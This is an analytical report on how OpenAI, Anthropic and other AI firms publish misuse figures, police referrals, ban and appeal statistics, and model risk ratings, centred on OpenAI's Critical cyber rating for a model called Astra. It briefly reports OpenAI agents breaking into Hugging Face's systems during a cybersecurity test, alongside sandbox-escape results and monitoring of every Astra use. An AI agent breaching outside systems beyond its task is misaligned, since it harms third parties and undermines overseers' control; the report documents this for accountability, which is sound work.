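The argument for more referrals is that they warn the police earlier. OpenAI sees only what a user types, while the police may know about past threats, calls to the home or access to guns. A chat that looks ambiguous to a reviewer could look alarming next to those facts. In Tumbler Ridge, a referral would have given the police almost eight months' warning, though nobody can know whether they would have found grounds to act.

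OpenAI's own staff disagreed before the shooting about how often to refer users to the police. According to Mint's summary of the Journal's reporting, employees met in the summer of 2025 to work out criteria for referrals using about ten cases, and the investigations team pushed for far more referrals. In one case, OpenAI had reported a high-school student in Tennessee who appeared to be planning a school shooting. In another, a teenager in Texas had spent hours role-playing an attack on his school, and had uploaded a map of the school and pictures of himself with a gun. OpenAI's leaders decided not to report him. As far as employees know, he has not hurt anyone, which could mean the leaders judged him correctly or were lucky.

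The legal team argued for more privacy, reportedly echoing Altman. OpenAI has pointed to the distress that too many referrals could cause, for instance to a young person and their family when the police turn up unannounced. People may also stop confiding in ChatGPT. OpenAI acknowledges in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) that some users are struggling or in distress, and ChatGPT can point them to a crisis line or someone they trust. A user who fears a visit from the police might say nothing or move to a chatbot that nobody monitors, though how many would do so is unknown.

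Telling parents is a milder option. Since July OpenAI has notified parents when it closes a teenager's account over violence, but only if the family has linked the accounts. The alert also has to arrive in time to help. CNA reports that Common Sense Media, a non-profit, found that alerts about self-harm, suicide and eating disorders often came late or not at all.

The disagreement over police referrals is partly about values, but it also turns on numbers that OpenAI has not published. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that reviewers examine 10,000 users and that ten of them would go on to attack someone:

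- **A strict test** catches five of the ten and wrongly picks out one in a thousand of the others. OpenAI makes about 15 referrals, and a third of them are correct.
- **A loose test** catches nine of the ten and wrongly picks out one in fifty of the others. OpenAI makes about 209 referrals, and roughly 4 per cent of them are correct.

With the loose test, reviewers find four more attackers but also report to the police about 190 more people who would never have hurt anyone. People could reasonably disagree about whether that is justified. Reviewers would also make about 210 referrals if they applied the strict test to 140,000 users, so a total of "over 200" cannot show whether OpenAI lowered its threshold for referral or examined more people. The two call for different responses.

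The number of reviewed cases would help distinguish between these explanations but would not give the error rate. To calculate that rate, OpenAI would need to know what happened to the people it referred and to those it did not. Some of this may never be known, because a police visit that prevents an attack can look just like a visit to someone harmless.

### What OpenAI published before the pressure

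The public could have known before the shooting that OpenAI sometimes called the police. In October 2025, KnowTechie's *OpenAI reveals how it’s battling scammers, spies, and sadbots* reported that human reviewers could contact law enforcement about a user who seemed to pose a serious threat to others. OpenAI was already under some pressure because a murder-suicide in Connecticut and several suicides that year had reportedly involved chatbots.

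OpenAI confirmed Van Rootselaar's ban once the Journal had the story. The press was also first to report the bans over poison and bioweapon requests. OpenAI described the looser test to Solomon after he had summoned its staff. O'Leary's letter also promised further work on "transparency regarding our reporting to law enforcement", but the first referral figure did not come for another eight months. That same month, the attorneys general of eight US states sued the company, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT*. OpenAI may have planned to release the figure anyway, so the timing is only weak evidence that the lawsuits prompted it.

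OpenAI had a good reason not to disclose one user's ban in June 2025, since she had a claim to privacy and had not yet attacked anyone. That reason does not apply to the total number of police referrals, or to the wording of the test OpenAI uses to decide on them. OpenAI was already publishing half-yearly counts of government requests for user data on its *Trust & transparency* page, and could have added a count of its own referrals.

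## Which misuse figures are published, and what they show

Anthropic publishes half-yearly figures for bans, appeals and reversals, starting with the second half of 2024. OpenAI has published a count of police referrals for one quarter, and its main transparency page gives no ban total.

### Anthropic's bans and appeals

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Reversals | Reversals per 100 appeals | Source |
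|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2 | Anthropic, February 2025 |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9 | Anthropic, August 2025 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3 | Anthropic, January 2026 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6 | Anthropic, July 2026 |

The ratios are approximate, since Anthropic rounds its figures and a reversal may settle an appeal from an earlier half-year.

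Anthropic's bans fell by more than a third, then doubled, then rose almost eightfold, and the company does not explain these changes alongside the figures. In the first half of 2026, it banned about 63,000 accounts a day. Staff are unlikely to have reviewed that many cases individually, so software probably made most of the decisions.

Many of these bans may have had nothing to do with dangerous requests. The first two editions mentioned only breaches of Anthropic's Usage Policy. In January 2026, Anthropic also mentioned its consumer and commercial terms of service and its rules on supported regions. But the new wording appeared beside the figure of 1.45 million, one edition before the jump, so it can't explain the jump unless Anthropic also began enforcing those rules much more strictly in 2026.

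Many paying customers seem to have broken the access rules. Sostav's *Anthropic могла заработать до $2,3 млрд на нарушителях правил доступа к Claude*, a Russian report, cites the newspaper Vedomosti, which drew on the documents for Anthropic's stock-market listing. According to the report, users who broke the rules may have brought in $1.66 billion to $2.33 billion from January to September 2026, or 5 to 7 per cent of revenue. They included resellers and people in countries where Claude is not officially available, such as Russia. Anthropic said that finding and blocking such accounts takes time and that it keeps receiving their payments until then. It tightened its checks in August and September, and owners of Russian accounts faced mass bans in October. The 11.4 million does not include those bans, which belong in the figure for the second half of the year.

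Some of the banned accounts may also be ones that dealers opened in bulk. *报告称 Claude 半年封杀 1140 万个账号，申诉后仅 4.2 万翻案*, an indignant Chinese article from ASI 启示录, attributes some of the bans to black-market accounts. It also describes users whom Anthropic banned within 15 minutes of signing up, before they had sent a message. If that is accurate, Anthropic did not ban them for anything they asked Claude.

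The appeal rate is weak evidence against the idea that nearly all the extra bans hit throwaway accounts. If they had, few of the owners would have appealed, and the rate should have dropped. It hardly changed, from 3.6 appeals per 100 bans in the second half of 2025 to 3.5 in the first half of 2026. The evidence is weak because a dealer who wants to sell an account may also appeal.

Anthropic does not publish user numbers with its ban figures, so user growth could explain much of the rise in bans. A mix of growth, stricter access rules and bulk sign-ups seems a more likely explanation than an eightfold rise in dangerous requests. Anthropic could confirm or refute this by publishing the number of bans for each reason.

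Reversals grew even faster than bans, from 1,700 to 42,000, or about 25-fold. Anthropic may have banned more people by mistake, or its reviewers may have become more willing to restore accounts. The success rate of about one in ten doesn't support ASI 启示录's view that appeals are almost useless, because a company that banned only rule-breakers would have no reason to reverse any ban. The individual complaints in the article are more worrying, if true. One is that a developer lost a paid account on 3 October and received a rejection that cited no specific rule.

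The figures give a rough range for wrongful bans in the first half of 2026. If reviewers judged the appeals correctly, there were at least 42,000. If Anthropic was also wrong about one in ten of the users who never appealed, there were about 1.2 million. The real number is probably between these, because wrongly banned users have more reason to appeal than people who opened accounts to resell them.

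### Two services with the same number of bans

Even a perfectly accurate ban count says little about how much misuse a company has missed. Suppose that two chatbots each have 100 million users and each ban 20,000 people in half a year, all of them correctly:

| | Service A | Service B |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 100 million | 100 million |
| People misusing the service | 100,000 | 25,000 |
| Share that the company catches | 20% | 80% |
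| Bans | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Misusers still active | 80,000 | 5,000 |

Service A still has sixteen times as many misusers as Service B. Dividing the bans by the number of users doesn't reveal this difference, because both companies ban two users in every 10,000.

Changes over time can mislead in the same way. If Service A improved its software and caught 40 per cent of misusers, it would ban 40,000 people and miss 60,000. Its published total would double, which would look alarming even though the service had become safer. Part of the rise in Anthropic's figures could come from better detection.

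To tell the two services apart, someone would have to review accounts that the services had not banned. In a random sample of 100,000 such accounts from each service, a reviewer who recognised every misuser would find about 80 at Service A and about five at Service B. Real reviewers would miss some misusers and would have to read many innocent conversations to find the rest, but the gap is so wide that even a poor estimate would probably reveal it.

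### Threat reports

OpenAI's threat reports describe selected cases of misuse in detail. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (Nimmo, Bumanglag and colleagues, 2025) gives a total of over 40 networks that OpenAI had disrupted and reported since February 2024, or about two a month. A network could be a few accounts or a large fraud business, so this total doesn't show how many accounts OpenAI banned.

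Reports on individual cases often omit the number of accounts too. Tech Monitor pointed out that an early 2025 OpenAI report gave neither the number of accounts removed nor the period in which OpenAI removed them. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the accounts in several cases as "a cluster" or "a small set".

These reports show how serious a case was, which a ban total cannot. In February 2026 OpenAI described a romance scam, probably run from Cambodia, that used a cluster of ChatGPT accounts and one API customer to target men in Indonesia. An automated "receptionist" flirted with the targets and passed them to human operators, who pressed them for larger and larger payments. The scammers also had ChatGPT write daily reports listing how much they hoped to take from each victim. OpenAI thought the operation was likely defrauding hundreds of people a month,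 but warned that its evidence came mainly from what the scammers had typed and that it could not verify their claims.

In another case, OpenAI banned a single account that it linked to a person associated with Chinese law enforcement. The user had ChatGPT edit status reports on a campaign against critics of the Chinese government. The campaign appeared to involve at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts on other platforms. ChatGPT refused to help plan an operation against Japan's prime minister, but later status reports suggested that the operation went ahead without it. In a ban total, this account would count the same as any other. The ban may have done little to stop the campaign, since its staff had other AI models.

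Anthropic also publishes case studies. According to Mint's *AI for bioweapons?*, Anthropic's September 2026 report covers misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including cyberattacks, fraud, surveillance and biological weapons. Anthropic stated that the cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it had chosen the most notable and novel ones, so they are no more representative than OpenAI's.

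One of the cases also shows how hard it can be to classify a request. Anthropic's systems blocked a request for help with a grant application for research on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus. The applicants wanted to make the virus spread more easily and evade the immune system. Anthropic acknowledged that such work can lead to better vaccines, but the researchers planned to do it at a military institute. A company that published bans by category would have to decide whether to count a case like this under biological weapons, and two companies could decide differently.

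Anthropic does sometimes count the accounts involved in an abuse. Süddeutsche Zeitung's *KI-Firma Anthropic* reports on Chinese companies' attempts to copy Claude's abilities by training their own models on its answers. Between May and July 2026, Anthropic detected more than 151 million exchanges with Claude made for this purpose, from over 3,500 accounts it considered fraudulent, or about 43,000 exchanges per account. This was one of the largest abuses Anthropic has described, but even if it had banned all 3,500 accounts in the first half of the year, they would have made up only about 0.03 per cent of its bans in that period.

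### Reports of child sexual abuse

American law requires online services to report child sexual abuse material they find to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), but not to search for it. OpenAI and Anthropic publish how many reports they make. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI made 126,597 and Anthropic made 15,079.

OpenAI's total is about 8.4 times Anthropic's, but the totals don't measure how dangerous each company's products are for children. OpenAI probably has far more users, and if it has more than 8.4 times as many as Anthropic, it makes fewer reports per user. The totals also depend on how much each company searches. A company that stopped searching would soon have almost nothing to report, and would appear safer than the others.

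OpenAI stated in its account of 2024 that it scans every image and video uploaded to its consumer services. Besides hash-matching, it uses classifiers from Thorn, a child-protection organisation, to detect new material. A human moderator checks what the classifiers find before OpenAI reports it. Anthropic also uses both methods, but only on its own services, so its total may not cover products that other companies build on Claude.

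Anthropic's series also shows how a new detection method can raise the count. In its edition for the first half of 2025, Anthropic mentioned only hash-matching and reported 613 pieces of content. For the second half, it also mentioned classifiers, and the total rose to 5,005. Some of that rise may come from the classifiers and some from more uploads, but Anthropic did not separate the two at the time.

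Anthropic broke down its reports for the first half of 2026: 12,614 came from hash-matching, 2,018 from the classifier for new material, and 193 from other cases, such as grooming or an imminent risk to a child. Most reports therefore concerned existing images that someone uploaded to Claude, rather than abusive material that the model produced. The three figures add up to 14,825, which is 254 short of the total, and Anthropic does not explain the difference. It also switched from counting pieces of content to counting reports, so the total, which appears to have tripled since the previous half-year, is not directly comparable with the earlier one.

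### What EU law adds

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online services to publish regular reports on how they moderate content. The European Commission says these must include the number of items a service took down and the error rate of its automated systems. Online platforms must also report how many users they suspended for misuse. Creatives Unite's *Tech Giants File Transparency Reports Under New DSA Rules* describes common templates that companies first had to use in early 2026. Before then, companies used different formats and labels, so outsiders could hardly compare their reports.

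OpenAI and Anthropic both filed reports for 2025, with the numbers in spreadsheets and explanations of how to read them in separate texts. Those texts show why the suspension figures are a poor guide to bans. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that the company files warnings under "suspension", so a user who received a warning but never lost access counts towards the suspensions. OpenAI may also take several actions over one piece of content, such as removing it and closing the account, and it counts each one, so the number of actions can be much larger than the number of people affected.

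For users in the EU from January to December, OpenAI's report covers ChatGPT, its search feature, the custom versions called GPTs, the developer forum and the video generator Sora 1. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only "some aspects" of Claude.ai, from May to December. Anthropic does not list those aspects in its overview, although it mentions blocking illegal web addresses through its outside search provider. It also says that the official templates are "not always suitable" for a service like Claude.ai.

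That complaint is reasonable, because the law deals largely with content that users share with others, while most chatbot conversations are private. OpenAI's 2024 report listed measures such as disabling the link to a shared conversation or removing a GPT from its public store. Someone who privately asks for a poison recipe shares nothing, so any action against them would appear mainly as a warning or a closed account. A total that counts this person together with someone who built an offensive GPT is little help in judging dangerous requests.

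OpenAI will have to report twice a year instead of once. Schumacher (2026), in *EU puts ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under stricter rules*, reports that on 31 August the Commission made ChatGPT the first chatbot to come under the law's stricter regime for services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Anthropic stays on the yearly schedule for now. It said its EU user numbers were "well below" the threshold in the six months to October 2025, but did not give a figure.

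Under the same law, OpenAI has published a user count that comes close to a denominator. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* puts the average monthly users of ChatGPT search in the EU at about 185.6 million for the six months to 30 September 2026. But OpenAI's 2025 report covers an earlier period and several other services, so dividing its figures by this user count would give a precise-looking rate with no clear meaning. OpenAI also warns against using the user count for other purposes.

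Social media companies have reported under the DSA for longer, and their record suggests that common templates are only a partial solution, because AI companies could fill in every box and still produce figures that nobody can compare. According to *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (2026), YouTube reported that its automated moderation had almost no recall for users' content and almost perfect recall for advertisements. YouTube probably calculated recall in an unusual way, since the first figure would otherwise mean that its software misses nearly every harmful video. Many platforms also left out the breakdown by language that the rules require.

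### Government requests for user data

The clearest of OpenAI's published series covers requests from governments for information about users. OpenAI separates requests for details such as a user's name, email address and payments ("non-content") from requests for what the user typed or uploaded ("content"). It counts emergency requests separately:

| Period | Non-content | Content | Emergency | Source |
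|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 57 | 13 | 1 | OpenAI |
| July–December 2025 | 224 | 75 | 10 | OpenAI |
| January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 | OpenAI |

Non-content requests rose almost elevenfold in eighteen months. Criminals may be using ChatGPT more. Police have also had time to learn that chat logs can be evidence, and more suspects now have an account for ordinary reasons. A request doesn't imply that the user broke OpenAI's rules, since detectives may want a fraudster's search for holiday flights or a murder victim's conversations.

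OpenAI also reports how often it disclosed data in response to these requests. In the second half of 2025, it did so for 146 of the 224 non-content requests, affecting 307 accounts, and for 62 of the 75 content requests, affecting 84 accounts. It disclosed no data for about a third of the non-content requests, but the figures do not show whether it objected to those requests or had nothing to disclose.

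American rules allow OpenAI to publish only a range for the national security requests it receives. For the second half of 2025, the range was 0 to 249 for both requests and accounts, so readers can't tell whether OpenAI received any. Anthropic also publishes half-yearly reports on government requests. As of July 2026, the latest covered the second half of 2025.

### Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI

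Google has long published moderation figures, but mostly for products other than its chatbot, Gemini. Its DSA report for the first half of 2025 covers Search, Maps, Play, Shopping and YouTube but not Gemini, so it doesn't show how many Gemini users Google banned.

An academic ranking provides indirect evidence about Microsoft, Meta and xAI. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on 100 one-point indicators of what they disclose, from their training data to their whistleblower policies. One indicator covers whether a company explains how it enforces its acceptable use rules, and another covers whether it publishes statistics on that enforcement. The researchers modelled these two partly on social media platforms' reports, and gave Meta's enforcement reports as an example. Meta therefore already publishes enforcement statistics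 of this kind, at least for its social networks.

The researchers contacted 23 companies. Seven, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, submitted reports about themselves. For six others, including Anthropic and xAI, the researchers compiled the reports from public sources. They also used an AI agent to look for documents they had missed, and checked the results by hand. Two researchers scored every indicator separately, agreed in 89 per cent of cases, and settled the rest by discussion. Companies could then dispute their scores, which raised scores by almost ten points on average, so a company's score depends partly on how much effort it put into answering.

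IBM came first with 95 points. xAI got 14, the joint lowest score, and Meta's score fell by 29 points, to about half of what it was the previous year. Google was in a middle group that averaged 36. Microsoft declined to take part. Of the companies that declined, one said it did not see itself as an AI developer and another said its team was too busy, but the researchers did not say which company gave which reason.

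These totals are only weak evidence of what companies publish about bans, because enforcement statistics account for one point in a hundred. A company could publish no ban figures and still score 95. Wan and colleagues found only two indicators on which OpenAI earned a point and Anthropic did not: rewards for reporting flaws and the retention of user data. OpenAI therefore did not outscore Anthropic on enforcement statistics.

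The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, which the researchers interpret as a decline in transparency. Some companies did stop disclosing things they had disclosed before. But the researchers also added 55 indicators and made some old ones stricter, and only half as many companies submitted reports, so part of the drop probably reflects a harder test. They also replaced their earlier indicators on whether companies justify enforcement decisions and allow appeals, so Anthropic's appeal and reversal figures, the most unusual part of what it publishes, no longer have an indicator of their own.

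## How risk classifications are published and revised

AI companies publish more about their models than about the users they ban. When OpenAI or Anthropic releases a major model, it publishes the model's risk rating and some of the test results behind it. Companies disclose much less about what happens to a rating after release, or about models they keep for their own use.

### What OpenAI promises to publish

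OpenAI has committed to assessing more models than it has committed to reporting on publicly. In its Preparedness Framework, it promises to assess every frontier model (one at the leading edge of ability) that it plans to release, as well as significant agents that only its own staff use, existing models whose conditions of use change a great deal, and small updates that turn out to be unexpectedly capable. But it promises to publish results only for "major deployments", a term it does not define. An internal agent could reach High, or an update could raise a released model to High, without OpenAI having a clear duty to announce it. The framework also has no procedure for lowering a rating, which is one reason the reported change to GPT-5's rating is hard to check.

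OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones, but it promises to acknowledge the change publicly. It must first judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and its safeguards must stay stricter than the rival's. The clause covers only safeguards, so the rating of OpenAI's own model would stay the same.

OpenAI does not promise to mark where it has redacted or summarised its results. A reader who finds two short paragraphs on a test cannot tell whether OpenAI did little testing or removed most of the description.

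OpenAI's chief executive, or a designee, makes the final decision on whether to release a model. The company's leadership appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) for one-year terms and can make decisions "without the SAG's participation". The framework hardly needs a separate rule for exceptions, because the chief executive decides whether a High model is safe enough to release and can accept any remaining risk. The main check is the board, which "may reverse a decision" or order a different course.

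The chief executive also makes the final decision on changes to the scale itself. OpenAI reviews the framework at least once a year, and the advisory group makes a recommendation on each proposed change. In April 2025 OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion, a model's ability to change what people believe, and dropped the levels "low" and "medium". Experts were divided over the revision, according to Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025). OpenAI has since brought persuasion back in part by covering "harmful manipulation" in a separate governance framework that it wrote for regulators.

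The second framework may also help with ratings that go out of date. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI has committed under EU rules to review at least every six months whether its reports on its most capable models need updating. It must revise a report if further training changes what the model can do, or if new integrations increase the risk. How much this helps outsiders depends on how much of each revised report they can read.

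### How other companies' rules differ

Anthropic has gone further than OpenAI in separating its risk reporting from its product launches. It rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, and the new version calls for regular Risk Reports on its models. Anthropic can redact these reports, and can use them to publish a judgement that changes between releases. Under the 2025 version of the policy, the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" decided whether a model had reached a threshold, and the board had to approve changes to the policy.

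In the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind aimed to inform government authorities if a model reached a critical capability level and posed an unmitigated, material risk to public safety. The public might learn of such a finding later or not at all. The company also extended its safety reviews to some large-scale uses of models inside Google, though this change concerned reviews more than publication.

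Meta's February 2025 framework had three risk levels: moderate, high and critical. Meta would hold back a high-risk model until it had reduced the risk to moderate, and would stop developing a critical-risk one. The models with the highest risk ratings are therefore the least likely to reach the stage at which a company normally publishes a card.

xAI took a different approach in August 2025 and set numerical targets. One was that its models should answer fewer than one in 20 of a set of restricted questions. An outsider can check a number like this more easily than a level such as High, but it measures how well the safeguards work and says little about how dangerous the model would be without them. xAI wrote that it "may" publish its results, and reserved the right to redact them.

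### Late and missing cards in 2025

These rules left companies room to release a model before explaining its risks, and in 2025 three of them published a card after the release or not at all. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on 25 March and published a model card in mid-April, saying that the March release was experimental. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April without a system card, saying that it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July. Dan Hendrycks, who advises the company on safety, said it had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but xAI did not publish a card until 20 August.

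Google's explanation is weaker than OpenAI's. People could already use Google's model, and calling it experimental did not limit what they could do with it. OpenAI said its model was less capable than ones already assessed. Such a model probably adds little danger, but outsiders had to take the comparison on trust.

All three companies have published more since then. Google issued a separate report on severe risks with Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, and xAI published a card for Grok 4.1 the same month. OpenAI published the card for Astra, its most capable model at the time, on the day of its release in September 2026. But OpenAI could still repeat its argument about GPT-4.1, because its framework lets it decide which models are "frontier" and which releases are "major". A card can also leave out other versions of the same model, as OpenAI's card for GPT-5.4 Thinking did with the more powerful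 GPT-5.4 Pro.

### Astra's route to a Critical rating

Astra is the best-documented case of a company changing its public position on a model's risk. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a Critical level in cybersecurity for Astra. Its previous models, up to GPT-5.6 Sol, had reached only High. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of its plans to delay the release (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

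OpenAI responded to its 7 August "cannot rule out" finding almost as if it were a rating. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its stricter security controls. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it had also responded by monitoring every use of Astra with tools, including uses outside training and testing. It estimated that its monitoring used roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity being monitored. When OpenAI published this on 18 August, a significant number of tasks involving Astra were still on hold.

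Whether OpenAI followed its own rule for Critical models is harder to judge. The rule requires the company to halt development only until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI listed new controls on the day it announced the finding, so it could argue that it had met this condition. But the framework sets out detailed security practices only for High models, so outsiders have no published Critical standard to compare those controls with. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but on 18 August it still described that update as future work.

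The rating was only one reason for the slowdown. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In response, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, although Astra had not taken part in the break-in. Outsiders cannot tell exactly how much of the slowdown was due to the rating and how much to the break-in.

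On 1 September OpenAI identified Astra as Critical and described some of its evidence. Astra had scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known security flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol and found two previously unknown flaws during the test. In work led by human experts, it also escaped the security sandbox of a well-protected browser to run commands on the underlying computer, and gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account.

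This evidence is impressive, but it does not clearly meet the written threshold. A model can reach Critical by finding and exploiting unknown flaws of all severity levels in "many hardened real-world critical systems", or by devising and carrying out new kinds of attack from a general instruction. OpenAI did not say which criterion Astra had met. OpenAI's plain-language summary resembles the first, though the expert tests it described covered one browser and one operating system. The company probably had more evidence, and it had a good reason not to publish working attacks on systems people still use.

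OpenAI's judgement that Astra was safe to release is even harder to check. The company reported that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in tests designed to get round its cyber protections, against 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but did not give a pass mark. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 revision, had already criticised the sections on safeguards for setting no required level of assurance, which it said made the framework a weak commitment.

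OpenAI initially limited Astra's most advanced cyber capabilities to a small group of testers and acknowledged that this would block some legitimate defensive work, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). On 5 November, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model for finding security flaws, to selected customers. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI had "raised" the classification from High to Critical. The High rating belonged to an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Cyber, so OpenAI was rating a new model rather than revising an existing rating.

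Tying publication to releases can leave out unreleased models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, covers another Astra model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which the company had held back. OpenAI chose to discuss it, but its framework does not clearly require a card for a model that is never released.

### Edits after publication

OpenAI keeps a dated log of changes at the top of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). As of 20 October, the log had six entries, none of which changed the Critical rating. On 9 September, OpenAI expanded its description of the limitations of its alignment tests, which check whether a model stays within its instructions. It also removed a chart it considered confusing and recorded the removal.

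The 22 September entry is the most useful for judging how OpenAI handles errors. OpenAI had run HealthBench, a test of how models answer health questions, with the wrong settings, so it replaced Astra's scores. The entry gives the date and cause of the correction but neither the old scores nor the new ones, so readers need a saved copy of the earlier version to find out how much the scores changed.

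Some changes are easy to miss even with a log. OpenAI added information on two more models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, as an appendix to the Astra card, so readers have to know to look there. The card also compares Astra with older models, and OpenAI warns that the older models' scores may come from later versions and may differ from those it published at launch. Two cards can therefore give different scores for a model with the same name, and both can be correct.

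OpenAI was less careful with its marketing. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had quietly raised some of Astra's scores on the launch page, with a disclaimer that each score was the maximum "at any effort". Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told the magazine that the system card did not always properly explain how OpenAI had run the tests. A higher score on a launch page does not change a risk rating, but readers use both the page and the system card to judge what a model can do, and only the card has a change log.

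### What a level leaves out

Readers cannot tell from a "High" rating alone how close a model came to the next level, and they learn even less from "below High." Until 2025 OpenAI could rate a model as medium, as it did with o1 for biological and chemical risks. Under the current scale, a model that is useless to a weapons maker gets the same label as one that narrowly misses High. OpenAI dropped the lower levels because they had played no part in its decisions. That makes sense inside the company, but outsiders no longer get an early warning that a model is approaching High.

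Anthropic's reporting shows how a second threshold can help. In its June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the company reported that one threshold for chemical and biological weapons had been reached but a higher one, for novel weapons, had not. It also judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. That judgment matters most, because a reader who saw only "not reached" might have assumed that the model posed little danger even without safeguards.

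The same level can also rest on very different evidence. OpenAI rated Astra Critical because it concluded that the model met the threshold. It rated GPT-5 High in biology only as a precaution, and ConductAtlas shows that the wording to that effect was still in place in September 2026. Anthropic also acted as a precaution in May 2025, when it applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had reached a weapons threshold. The distinction makes little difference to the safeguards, but it matters a lot when interpreting a later change. A company may withdraw a precautionary rating simply because it has finished its tests, whereas withdrawing a rating based on a firm finding requires it to explain why the finding was wrong.

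Test scores near a threshold also need explaining, because models often refuse to answer dangerous questions, which can make them look less capable than they are. To avoid underestimating them, OpenAI counts refusals as successes in some of its tests. If a model solves 60 of 100 tasks, fails 20 and refuses 20, OpenAI would report 80 per cent, although the true figure could be anywhere from 60 to 80. If the next version also refuses ten of the tasks the first one failed, its score rises to 90 per cent even though it has learned nothing new about biology. *GPT-6 Astra*, a review on the forum LessWrong, suggests that this adjustment may have caused the few large jumps in Astra's results. The reviewer lowered their estimate of the model's abilities after reading the tests. OpenAI's method is a sensible precaution, but it makes scores a poor guide to how fast the danger is growing.

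Disagreement inside the company is the hardest thing for outsiders to see. The chair of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group makes any final decision the group needs, and the company does not promise to publish votes or minority views. Someone reading a system card could not tell whether the experts had agreed on a rating or split evenly over it.

### Whether the framework binds OpenAI

*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) examines how much the framework obliges OpenAI to do. The paper uses affordance theory, which studies the actions that an object makes possible or difficult. A speed bump, for example, discourages fast driving. The paper sorts the framework's clauses by whether they allow, encourage, discourage, request, demand or refuse an action by OpenAI's leadership, its advisory group or its board committee.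 It also compares the risks that OpenAI tracks with a list of 24 kinds of AI risk compiled at MIT.

They concluded that the framework requests tests for a small minority of risks and requires none. They also read it as encouraging OpenAI to release models with medium capabilities for severe harm and allowing the chief executive to release even more dangerous ones. The framework's text supports some of these claims better than others.

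The claim that the framework demands nothing is true only in the sense that it would be true of any voluntary policy. OpenAI uses firm language, writing that every covered model "undergoes" a set of tests and that High models "must have" safeguards. Coggins and colleagues still class these as requests, partly because the framework is "materially nothing more than a PDF file". The same could be said of any company document, so this reasoning cannot separate a strict framework from a loose one. The count of risks also covers only this framework. The researchers acknowledge that OpenAI tests for many other problems, such as bias and made-up answers, outside it.

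The claim that the framework "encourages" the release of models with medium capabilities is the weakest of the three. The first version of the framework (OpenAI, 2023) already allowed the release of models that scored medium or below. The 2025 revision removed the medium label but did not make these models easier to release, so "encourages" is too strong.

The finding about the chief executive holds up much better. The text plainly lets the chief executive reject the advisory group's recommendations or decide without them. The board can reverse the decision, but Coggins and colleagues doubt that it would, partly because they believed that Sam Altman, the chief executive, helped lead the responsible committee. He did when OpenAI set up the committee in May 2024, but by September 2024 he had left and the company had reorganised it under Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University.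 Their other reason, that the board tried and failed to hold Altman to account in 2023, is stronger. They are also right that the chief executive has more freedom if rivals release dangerous models, but they mention OpenAI's conditions on that freedom, including a promise to announce the change, only in an endnote.

With Astra, OpenAI delayed a valuable product and accepted heavy monitoring costs, which is some evidence that the framework can influence an expensive decision. This does not refute Coggins and colleagues, who argue that nothing guarantees the same conduct next time. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for a release, but it does not specifically promise to reveal when the chief executive has rejected the advisory group's advice. An honest account would presumably mention such a disagreement, but the public has to rely on the company to disclose it.

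### The case for company discretion

There are good reasons to let a company use its judgement. Tests go out of date quickly, as ExploitBench did. A rule that tied the Critical rating to that score would have made OpenAI rely on a result it no longer trusted. Staff who know the model can replace a bad test within weeks, whereas a regulator or a standards body might take a year.

Discretion also makes early warnings easier. OpenAI published its doubts about Astra 25 days before it reached a firm conclusion. If it had needed proof first, the public would probably have heard nothing until September. A company that expects every provisional rating to bind it permanently has a reason to say nothing until it is certain. Publishing too much detail can also be dangerous, because a full account of the browser attack would help criminals as much as it would help critics.

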